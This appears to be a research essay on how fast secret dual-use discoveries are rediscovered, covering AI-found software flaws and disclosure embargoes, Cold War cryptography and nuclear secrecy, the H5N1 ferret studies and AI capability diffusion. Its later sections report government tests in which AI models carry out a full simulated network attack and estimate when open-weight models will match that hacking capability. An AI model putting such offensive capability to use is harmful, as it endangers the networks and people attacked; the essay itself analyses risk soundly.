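A new tool can raise the hazard in this way, and by spring 2026 many researchers were using large language models to search for flaws. On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley, who works on the cloud software OpenStack, wrote to oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, and described a "seemingly unending deluge" of the resulting reports. In his message, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he asked whether it still made sense to keep such flaws under embargo.

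Other maintainers described their own experience with duplicate reports. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, wrote in the same thread that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw before its embargo ended. Greg KH (2026), a developer of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, added that duplicates were arriving within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. In May, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. In one case, a second researcher reported a Linux flaw nine hours after the first.

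Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes a researcher named Anand who reported a flaw in an online shop, then learned that ten other people had reported it over six weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a worker who sorts incoming reports told him that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports follow within days. Anand then asked how many others had found the shop's flaw and had not reported it.

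Nobody in these accounts set out to measure a rate, and maintainers are more likely to remember a week of duplicates than a week without any. But the accounts come from people who work on different software and have no obvious reason to exaggerate, so repeats had probably become more common. If Bagnall's estimate of a third is roughly right, the same arithmetic that gave 22% for the earlier trackers implies that at least half of the valid reports to Samba concerned a bug that someone else had also reported.

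The reason for the increase in repeat reports is less clear. The models may lead different people to the same flaws. But repeats would also increase if more people were searching with any tool, or if overwhelmed maintainers took longer to publish fixes, leaving more time for a second report. Bagnall also observed that the invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways. This suggests that people report the same flaws because the flaws are real, and not just because the models repeat the same mistakes.

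Stanley also raised the possibility that companies train their language models on what users type, so one researcher's discovery could help someone else use the model to find the same flaw. The second discovery would then be an informed reproduction, though the finder wouldn't know it. This can't easily explain duplicates that arrive within hours or days, because a company needs time to train and release a new version. It could matter for a flaw that stays secret for a year.

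We also can't infer from the duplicates how long a collection like BUSBY's would now stay secret, because the models may be finding the easier flaws repeatedly and missing the difficult ones. Tests of whether cheaper models can find already known flaws provide more direct evidence.

### Whether embargoes still help

*vulnerability embargos are dead* (jericho.blog, 2026) points out that people could always break an embargo by finding the flaw themselves, but argues that the risk is now much greater. Jacob Bachmeyer took the most radical position on oss-security, arguing that a language model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat whatever it finds as already public. In a later message, Bachmeyer (2026) added that one malicious user of a similar model is enough to produce an attack, and that maintainers cannot know whether such a user exists.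 If an embargo slows the fix, he would refuse the embargo and repair the flaw in public.

A flaw that a few strangers may know about is very different from one that everybody can read about, so the claim that such flaws are effectively public goes too far. Bagnall estimated that about two-thirds of Samba's valid bugs had only one report, though other people may have found some of those without reporting them. Another participant in the thread, whom Bachmeyer quotes, called it absurd to publish the reports, because open-source teams can deal with private ones more on their own schedule.

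Whether an embargo reduces the risk of attack depends on how long it lasts and how likely it is that an attacker already has the flaw. Suppose maintainers could fix a flaw in 7 days by working in public, during which every attacker would know about it. Under an embargo, only an attacker who already has the flaw could use it. A 14-day embargo would therefore reduce the expected number of days on which an attacker can use the flaw if the chance that one already has it is below 50%. For a 90-day embargo, that chance must be below about 8%.

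The comparison is somewhat unfair to embargoes because it treats a day when one attacker knows about the flaw as being as bad as a day when they all do. It also leaves out attackers who find the flaw partway through the embargo, and including them would count against long embargoes. Even so, the once-common 90-day embargo looks much harder to defend if a third of flaws have a second finder within weeks. Stanley suggested keeping embargoes short.

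One reason to keep some coordination is that attacks now come sooner after a fix is released. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong, and language models make it easier to work back from the patch to an exploit. According to The Decoder, Anand did this in 30 minutes for React, a widely used tool for building websites, while experienced specialists used to need days. Bagnall argued that this makes it more important for everyone who distributes a program to release the fix at the same time, which requires them to know about it beforehand.

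He also doubted that one rule would suit every project. Some programs on his colleagues' workstations update automatically, but some of the same engineers seem to spend much of their time planning OpenStack upgrades. Publishing a flaw early does less harm when most users will have the fix the next day than when they will need months to install it.

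## What became of earlier dual-use discoveries that were kept secret?

A software flaw is a small secret, and anyone with a computer and a copy of the program can look for it. Governments and companies have also withheld much larger findings from dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. These cases are too few to estimate a rediscovery rate. But declassified papers and memoirs often show when the first group succeeded, who knew about it and what the second group had heard, so we can measure the lag between the two discoveries and get some idea of why it was long or short.

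### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely to thousands of users was a heavy burden for any army. Public-key cryptography removes the need for these deliveries. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps private a second key, which is needed to decrypt it. *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares this to leaving open padlocks at the post office, so that anyone can lock a box that only the padlocks' owner can open.

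James Ellis of GCHQ got the idea for non-secret encryption from an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) describes that researcher's scheme, in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line so that an eavesdropper hears only noise. The receiver knows what noise he added and can subtract it, so the caller needs no secret. In January 1970 Ellis argued that the same should be possible for digital messages, but neither he nor his colleagues had the mathematics to make it work. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit from Cambridge, heard about the problem and found a method, by his own account in about half an hour. Early in 1974 his friend Malcolm Williamson described another in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, which needed three bits of traffic for every bit of message, compared with two for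 Cocks's method.

Academics knew nothing of GCHQ's work. In autumn 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, worked out a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford had the general idea of public keys by 1975, and in 1976 they published it with a more practical method of key agreement. Their work helped Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT find the RSA cipher, which is nearly the same as Cocks's, by April 1977. Nobody has shown that any of the six had help from GCHQ.

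Ellis was a little under five years ahead of Merkle, and Cocks was about three years and five months ahead of RSA. Williamson's lead is harder to establish. GCHQ dates his version of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange to 1974, but he only wrote it up in August 1976, after they had devised theirs.

GCHQ lost part of its lead by moving slowly. It took nearly four years to turn Ellis's idea into a working method, while Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed about five months after Diffie and Hellman's main paper came out in November 1976. Cocks solved the problem almost as soon as he heard about it, so GCHQ's delay may have come mostly from how few people were allowed to know about the problem.

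The two groups may not have made quite the same discovery. Schneier argues that GCHQ did not see its method as a way to manage keys, and that its mathematicians never thought of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. The padlock story in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* suggests that Ellis was thinking about key delivery. Schneier's point about signatures holds, and signatures later became about as important as the encryption.

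GCHQ kept quiet about its own work on public-key cryptography for 21 years after Diffie and Hellman published theirs. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explains that most scientists want to publish first, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible. His history came out in December 1997, on the 1st according to Schneier, and Blaze (1997) recommended it to other cryptographers on the 16th in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that the history was the first of six papers, written between 1970 and 1987, that the agency released. It also reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ's director published two of Ellis's original 1970 papers only around the time of a speech at MIT in 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified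 James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

In 1996, the public record still dated the invention of public-key cryptography several years too late. The date accepted since then may also be too late. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), claimed that the agency had the idea in the 1960s, and Schneier wrote in 1998 that outsiders still did not know whether it had.

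### Differential cryptanalysis

In May 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked the public for a cipher to protect unclassified data. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, none of the proposals met the criteria, and IBM submitted its cipher in response to a second call in August 1974. The bureau had asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. The bureau published the full algorithm but didn't explain the choice of certain lookup tables, and many people suspected that the tables hid a deliberate weakness.

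Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers. IBM called it the "T attack", and academics later named it differential cryptanalysis.

The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. DES mixes its key into a message using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If a and b are corresponding pieces of the two messages and k is a piece of the key, then (a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b. The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing it.

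The lookup tables make this hard because the same input difference can produce several output differences, so the attacker has to guess a likely path through the cipher's 16 rounds. IBM chose the tables so that any one guess about a table is right for at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, or a quarter of the time. It also aimed to make every path pass through at least 1.6 tables a round on average. In the best attack, the path must hold for 12 rounds, or about 19 tables. At one in four per table, the chance of that is (1/4)^19, or about one in 275 billion. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

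After talking to the NSA, IBM decided to publish none of this, because the explanation would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith writes that disclosure would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. This suggests that the NSA already knew of the attack, in which case IBM had rediscovered it and the secret was older than 1974.

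Outsiders took about 14 years to rediscover the attack. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Biham and Shamir began work on the attack the same year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated it on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, again using it on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed.

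After a long wait, three groups rediscovered the technique within about two years of each other, though Murphy may have known of Shamir's demonstration. The most likely reason is that few academics worked on ciphers in 1974, but many more did after public-key cryptography became popular, and FEAL gave them a weaker target than DES to practise on. An estimate of the hazard rate made in 1984, after ten years without a rediscovery, would have been far too low for the next five years.

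Coppersmith was writing about his own work twenty years later, and he admits to strong opinions about it. But the tables published in 1977 support his main claim independently of his memory. They resist the attack far better than randomly chosen tables would, which is hard to explain unless the designers knew about the attack.

### Fission papers and the missing physicists

Nuclear physicists tried to keep results secret before any government required it. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published evidence that uranium atoms can split. Within weeks Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, was asking colleagues to withhold results related to a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published its measurements that spring, and the effort collapsed.

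Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission. The committee could withhold a paper, but the paper kept its original submission date so that its author would not lose credit. One withheld paper, a May 1940 letter by Louis Turner of Princeton, suggested that neutrons could turn the common form of uranium into a new element able to sustain a chain reaction. It appeared in print in 1946.

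Withholding Turner's letter did not keep the idea from other countries. In July 1940, less than two months after the letter, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker made much the same suggestion in a secret report to the German army, although he picked the wrong new element. Two physicists in Cambridge, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather, also arrived at the idea within the year. The lag was short because the physics behind it was already in print.

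Secrecy worked better for a measurement of graphite. Enrico Fermi's group in New York found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the figure. When Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg in early 1941, he got a value for absorption that was too high, apparently because of impurities, and the Germans relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, since another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out the problem of impurities. Still, a published American figure would probably have led Bothe to check his sample.

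The censorship was also visible from abroad. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits with no outside trigger. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how others had responded to the discovery. He found no responses, and nothing on fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to say so.

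How much a reader can infer from a gap in the published literature depends on how many papers would normally have appeared. Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have changed much, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British bomb project since 1941. He could infer from the missing papers only that capable people thought a bomb was worth attempting, not how to build one.

### The hydrogen bomb in five states

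A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off a much larger explosion. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found the design that made this practical in early 1951, and four other states later arrived at something similar. The third column of the table gives each state's first successful test with a force of at least a million tons of TNT.

| State | First fission test | First megaton test | Years between the two | Years after the American megaton test |
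|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

The lags behind the Americans in the last column mostly depend on when each state could start. China's 15-year lag doesn't show that the secret held for that long, because China did not have a fission bomb until 1964 and then needed less than three years to build a hydrogen bomb.

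People still argue about how independent the Soviet design was. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, passed early hydrogen bomb ideas to Moscow, but he was in a British prison by the time Teller and Ulam came up with their design. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet designers, recalled in his memoirs that several of his colleagues had the crucial idea at about the same time in 1954. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested in 1990 that Soviet scientists could have worked it out from the fallout of the 1952 test. Yuli Khariton, who had led the Soviet weapons laboratory, replied that Soviet scientists could not yet collect and analyse such fallout properly. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked on American weapons, suspected a second spy, but nobody has publicly proved there was one.

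The disagreement is hard to settle partly because Fuchs's material contained one ingredient of the later design, though neither side seems to have understood its importance when he handed it over. It could have prompted the Soviet idea years later, or Sakharov's group could have reached the idea without using it.

Whether or not spies or fallout helped the Soviet designers, they knew that the Americans had built a hydrogen bomb, as did the British, Chinese and French. All four were therefore reproducing a result they knew was possible. The French may also have had help in choosing a design. Michel Carayol proposed the right approach in April 1967, and according to French accounts, a senior British weapons scientist later hinted to a French attaché that it was the one to pursue. Such a hint contains very little information, but it can save a laboratory years of work on the alternatives.

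### The Nth Country Experiment

The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how well secrecy protected the design of the older fission bomb. Between 1964 and 1967, it asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design one using only public information. They spent about three person-years on it, and the laboratory's experts judged that their design would have worked.

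This was an informed reproduction under favourable conditions. The physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could draw on twenty years of published nuclear physics. When they needed an experiment, laboratory staff told them what the result would have been, so they did not have to run it. The outcome is good evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy about the basic design no longer held back a competent team. It is much weaker evidence about 1945, when nobody outside the project could be sure that a bomb would explode.

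### Two laboratories and a bird flu virus

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it has not spread easily between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin separately produced versions that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Both groups had submitted papers by that autumn, so their results came months apart at most.

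In December an advisory board to the US government recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board worried about misuse, and other critics worried more about an accidental release. Supporters of full publication said health agencies needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had a workable way to give the details only to people with a good reason to see them. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

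The near tie made secrecy look less useful, since censoring one group would have done little while another had a similar result. But it did not show that many laboratories were about to do the same. Both groups were among the most experienced in the world, and the US National Institutes of Health had funded both to study what would make such viruses spread.

### Thousands of ordinary secrets

People tell the stories of GCHQ and the hydrogen bomb because they are remarkable, so evidence on less famous secrets is useful. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines a Second World War programme under which the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret. The office issued about 11,200 orders, or one for roughly every 25 applications. In some fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, the orders covered more than half of applications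 at the height of the war. Officials lifted some orders early, but most stayed in force until 30 November 1945, when the office cancelled nearly all that remained. Fewer than 800 were left at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

That shared end date let Gross measure how secrecy affected later invention. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so he could not simply compare secret patents with open ones. Instead, he measured the gap in later citations between secret patents and others from the same field and year, and examined how that gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

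Among secret patents whose owners had no contract with the government's war-research office, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to later be cited than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the gap then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed work building on these inventions rather than causing people to forget them permanently.

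Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field also became less likely to patent there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. If they stopped inventing in that field, secrecy hid existing results and also made them less likely to be rediscovered, because fewer people were working in the field. But some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks this is less likely because the effect was strongest among small firms.

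To test whether secret patent applications leaked, Gross took 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents and traced them through other patents and Google's scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. After that, they immediately became more common and remained so. This is decent evidence that the applications did not leak. It is little help in judging whether anyone rediscovered the inventions, because a second inventor might have used different words, and if he applied for a patent, the office would probably have ordered him to keep the invention secret too.

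The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allowed the government to issue secrecy orders on inventions in peacetime as well as wartime. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the government must renew each order every year and that the list of subjects that can trigger one is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent figure of 6,543, but no official table confirms it yet.

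New secrecy orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in 2024, according to Patent Office figures collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The totals overstate how much is hidden, because 145 of the 356 orders were of the mildest type, which restricts exports but allows other disclosure for business purposes. Most orders also cover inventions that the government made or paid for, and only 76 of the 674 new orders in those five years were imposed on private inventors. Some of those inventors may have rediscovered something that an agency already had, but the figures don't show how many.

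### Comparing the lags

The table measures each lag from the first known success to the next one, whether or not either group had published.

| Finding | First known finder | Next known finder | Lag | Help from the first finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | Just under 5 years | None known |
| RSA-type cipher | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | None known |
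| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 by GCHQ's account | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1988 | About 14 years | None known |
| Turner's idea about uranium | Turner, May 1940 | Weizsäcker, July 1940 | Under 2 months | None known |
| Practical hydrogen bomb design | Teller and Ulam, 1951 | Soviet designers, 1954 | About 3 years | News of success; more is disputed |
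| H5N1 that spreads between ferrets | Fouchier or Kawaoka, 2011 | The other, 2011 | Months at most | None known |

Averaging these lags would be unwise, because the table includes a secret only if someone found it again and the first finder's work later came to light. Secrets that nobody found again are missing, which makes the lags look too short. The table also leaves out second finders who kept quiet. If Soviet cryptographers discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1980, for example, the true lag was 6 years, not 14. The missing cases are unlikely to appear soon. Over the five years to 2024, the government lifted only about 0.3% of its patent secrecy orders a year, and at that pace about three-quarters of the current orders would still be in force in a century. Gross found two wartime patent applications on cryptography that stayed secret until 2000.

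The nuclear lags also include the years a state needed to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which took large factories even once it knew how a bomb worked. The young physicists at Livermore had a sound design but no means of building it. Cocks's method, by contrast, was nearly a capability as soon as he wrote it down, because anyone who read it could program a computer to use it.

Training a leading AI system from scratch is more like the nuclear case. A rival who learns the method still has to pay for specialised chips, so the idea may spread well before the capability does. The comparison is imperfect because companies buy these chips for ordinary business, whereas almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own plutonium. A prompting technique or a cheap method of further training is more like Cocks's note. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model and can run it already has the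 expensive part and lacks only the technique.

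## How fast have other groups reproduced new AI capabilities?

AI developers usually announce a new capability with a date and test scores, and their rivals do the same when they catch up, so the lags are easier to measure than in wartime physics. But the second group has nearly always heard about the first group's result. Most of these cases are therefore informed reproductions, and a lag means little without some idea of what the second group knew.

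### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, and withheld the largest version because it feared misuse. That August, two master's students at Brown University published their own model of the same size as the withheld version, 1.5 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues value the computing at about $50,000 and say that the students had no prior experience in language modelling.

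The students had a lot of help in reproducing GPT-2. OpenAI had published a paper on the model's design and on how it gathered the training text, and had released smaller versions of the model. Most of the students' code and settings came from Grover, a similar model by other researchers, and Google donated the computing power. OpenAI had not explained exactly how it cleaned its text, and the students could not get an answer when they asked, so they wrote their own filters. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

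The six-month lag probably had more to do with when someone tried than with how hard the work was. Grover's developers had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by May, three months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI released its own largest version in November. The work also gets cheaper every year. Willison (2024) links to instructions for reproducing the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20.

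### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. According to Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the paper. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until a year later, in December 2021.

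OpenAI was also slow to publish. Cottier estimates that it could have released the GPT-3 paper about four months earlier, which would make DeepMind's true lag about 11 months.

Meta was the first group to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed. Its model, OPT-175B, appeared in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture and scores within 2% of the original. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

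| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These estimates are Cottier's and have wide ranges ($15 million to $130 million for GPT-3's total cost). Better chips account for much of the fall in cost, and published methods and free software also made the work easier.

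DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing to replicate GPT-3. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that such a model would be so useful and that making models larger would improve them so predictably. Most other groups could read the GPT-3 paper but could not afford the computing, or had nobody who had trained a model that large. Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that with a total computing budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, whereas with $10 million, about four people with two years' experience might have done it.

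He also estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier work on how performance improves with size, another group would have found one or the other in about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind took about as long with access to the paper. The comparison is loose, because working out how performance depends on size is easier than building the model, but it suggests that publication may have helped later groups more than the first rival.

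### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did far better than earlier models on hard mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, and that scores rose with more of this training and with longer reasoning. It published a few sample chains of reasoning but hid the rest from users, and it did not describe the algorithm.

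On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. The same week Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar model called Kimi k1.5.

DeepSeek's method starts with a model that has finished pre-training. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, say 16, and the program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

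advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change in one step. It repeats this thousands of times with new attempts. In the purest version, nobody shows the model how to reason. Habits such as checking a result become more common because attempts that include them are right more often.

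DeepSeek first trained a model with this method alone, which raised its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from about 16% to 71%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek trained the model on worked examples before applying the method, mainly to make its reasoning readable, and trained it further afterwards.

The formula may also explain why several groups could succeed at about the same time. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the method only works with a model that can already solve some of the problems. Once several companies had models that good, each could get results from the same simple procedure.

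DeepSeek probably rediscovered some of R1's method independently, but its decision to pursue that method at scale may well have been informed by OpenAI's o1. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote that January that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. This is fairly good evidence, since he knew how o1 worked and had little reason to flatter a competitor, though he could judge DeepSeek's independence only from its paper. DeepSeek had published part of the method, its way of comparing attempts within a group, in February 2024, seven months before o1. But only after o1 came out in September could it be sure that a large investment in reinforcement learning would be worthwhile. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, although a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed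 in Landmark Paper* thinks later replications show that the recipe probably works without them.

Kimi k1.5 strengthens the case that more than one group discovered the method independently. Moonshot used a different formula for updating the weights, but it also rewarded final answers and did not use a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, though many researchers had expected to need one.

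The lag depends on which releases we compare. R1 came four months after the o1 preview but less than seven weeks after the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December. DeepSeek had put an early version of R1 online in November, ten weeks after the preview. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. It adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make all the true lags longer.

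### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated computer networks to measure how much of an attack a model can carry out without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The simulation has no defenders, so completing the attack is easier than breaking into a well-protected company.

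In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of the attack. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and by May it had finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains in cyber capability weren't limited to one family of models.

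Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out less than a month apart. Training a large model takes months, so OpenAI must have been well into building GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced its result, and the announcement can hardly have helped. Of all the cases here, this is the closest to an independent rediscovery of a dangerous capability, although the two companies draw on the same research and hire from the same pool of people. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI very probably already had a nearly equal system that the public did not know about.

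### How far behind are open-weight models?

The time until an open-weight model matches a capability is a much better guide to when everyone will have it than the gap between two leading companies.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compared open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, meaning that the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. By this lenient test, the average gap was four months. It grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright.

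AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a longer task with many steps, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

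| Source | Models or period covered | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
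| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Models tested over 10 months | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. All of these figures compare an open-weight model with the earlier closed model it matched, so they leave out every capability that no open-weight model has matched yet, including the hardest ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index, on which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but was still nine points behind the best closed model at the time.

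Epoch AI places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its index of hacking benchmarks. If open-weight models kept following the old trend six months behind, they would match Mythos Preview after about 13 months, in roughly May 2027. They could get there sooner if Mythos Preview's success changes what their developers work on, as o1's success seems to have done. AISI warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months should not be used to predict when open-weight models will match the jumps of April 2026.

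### What sets the lag

Computing power matters most for groups that are not already close to the leading companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Most of what AI companies spend on computing goes to experiments. A follower that learns the results can skip some of these experiments, but still needs perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu have not been able to skip many, and still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

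The three months are a rough minimum, but only for capabilities that need a new large model. Reinforcement learning on an existing model takes much less computing, which may be why several companies followed o1 so quickly. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative.

Data was less of an obstacle. Cottier estimates that the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000, roughly a thirtieth of what an average project to build such a model spent on computing. For reasoning models, what is scarce is large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check. A follower can use distillation in place of some of these problems, and Epoch AI guesses that this could make its computing several times more effective.

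Researchers who change companies or gossip with people elsewhere spread knowledge that papers leave out. Someone who has watched training runs fail, for example, can help a new employer avoid the same failures. But researchers also move from followers to leaders, and the richest companies can pay the most, so this movement may not help followers much overall. Published research also helps both leaders and followers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. After DeepSeek published R1, American companies could read how it worked too.

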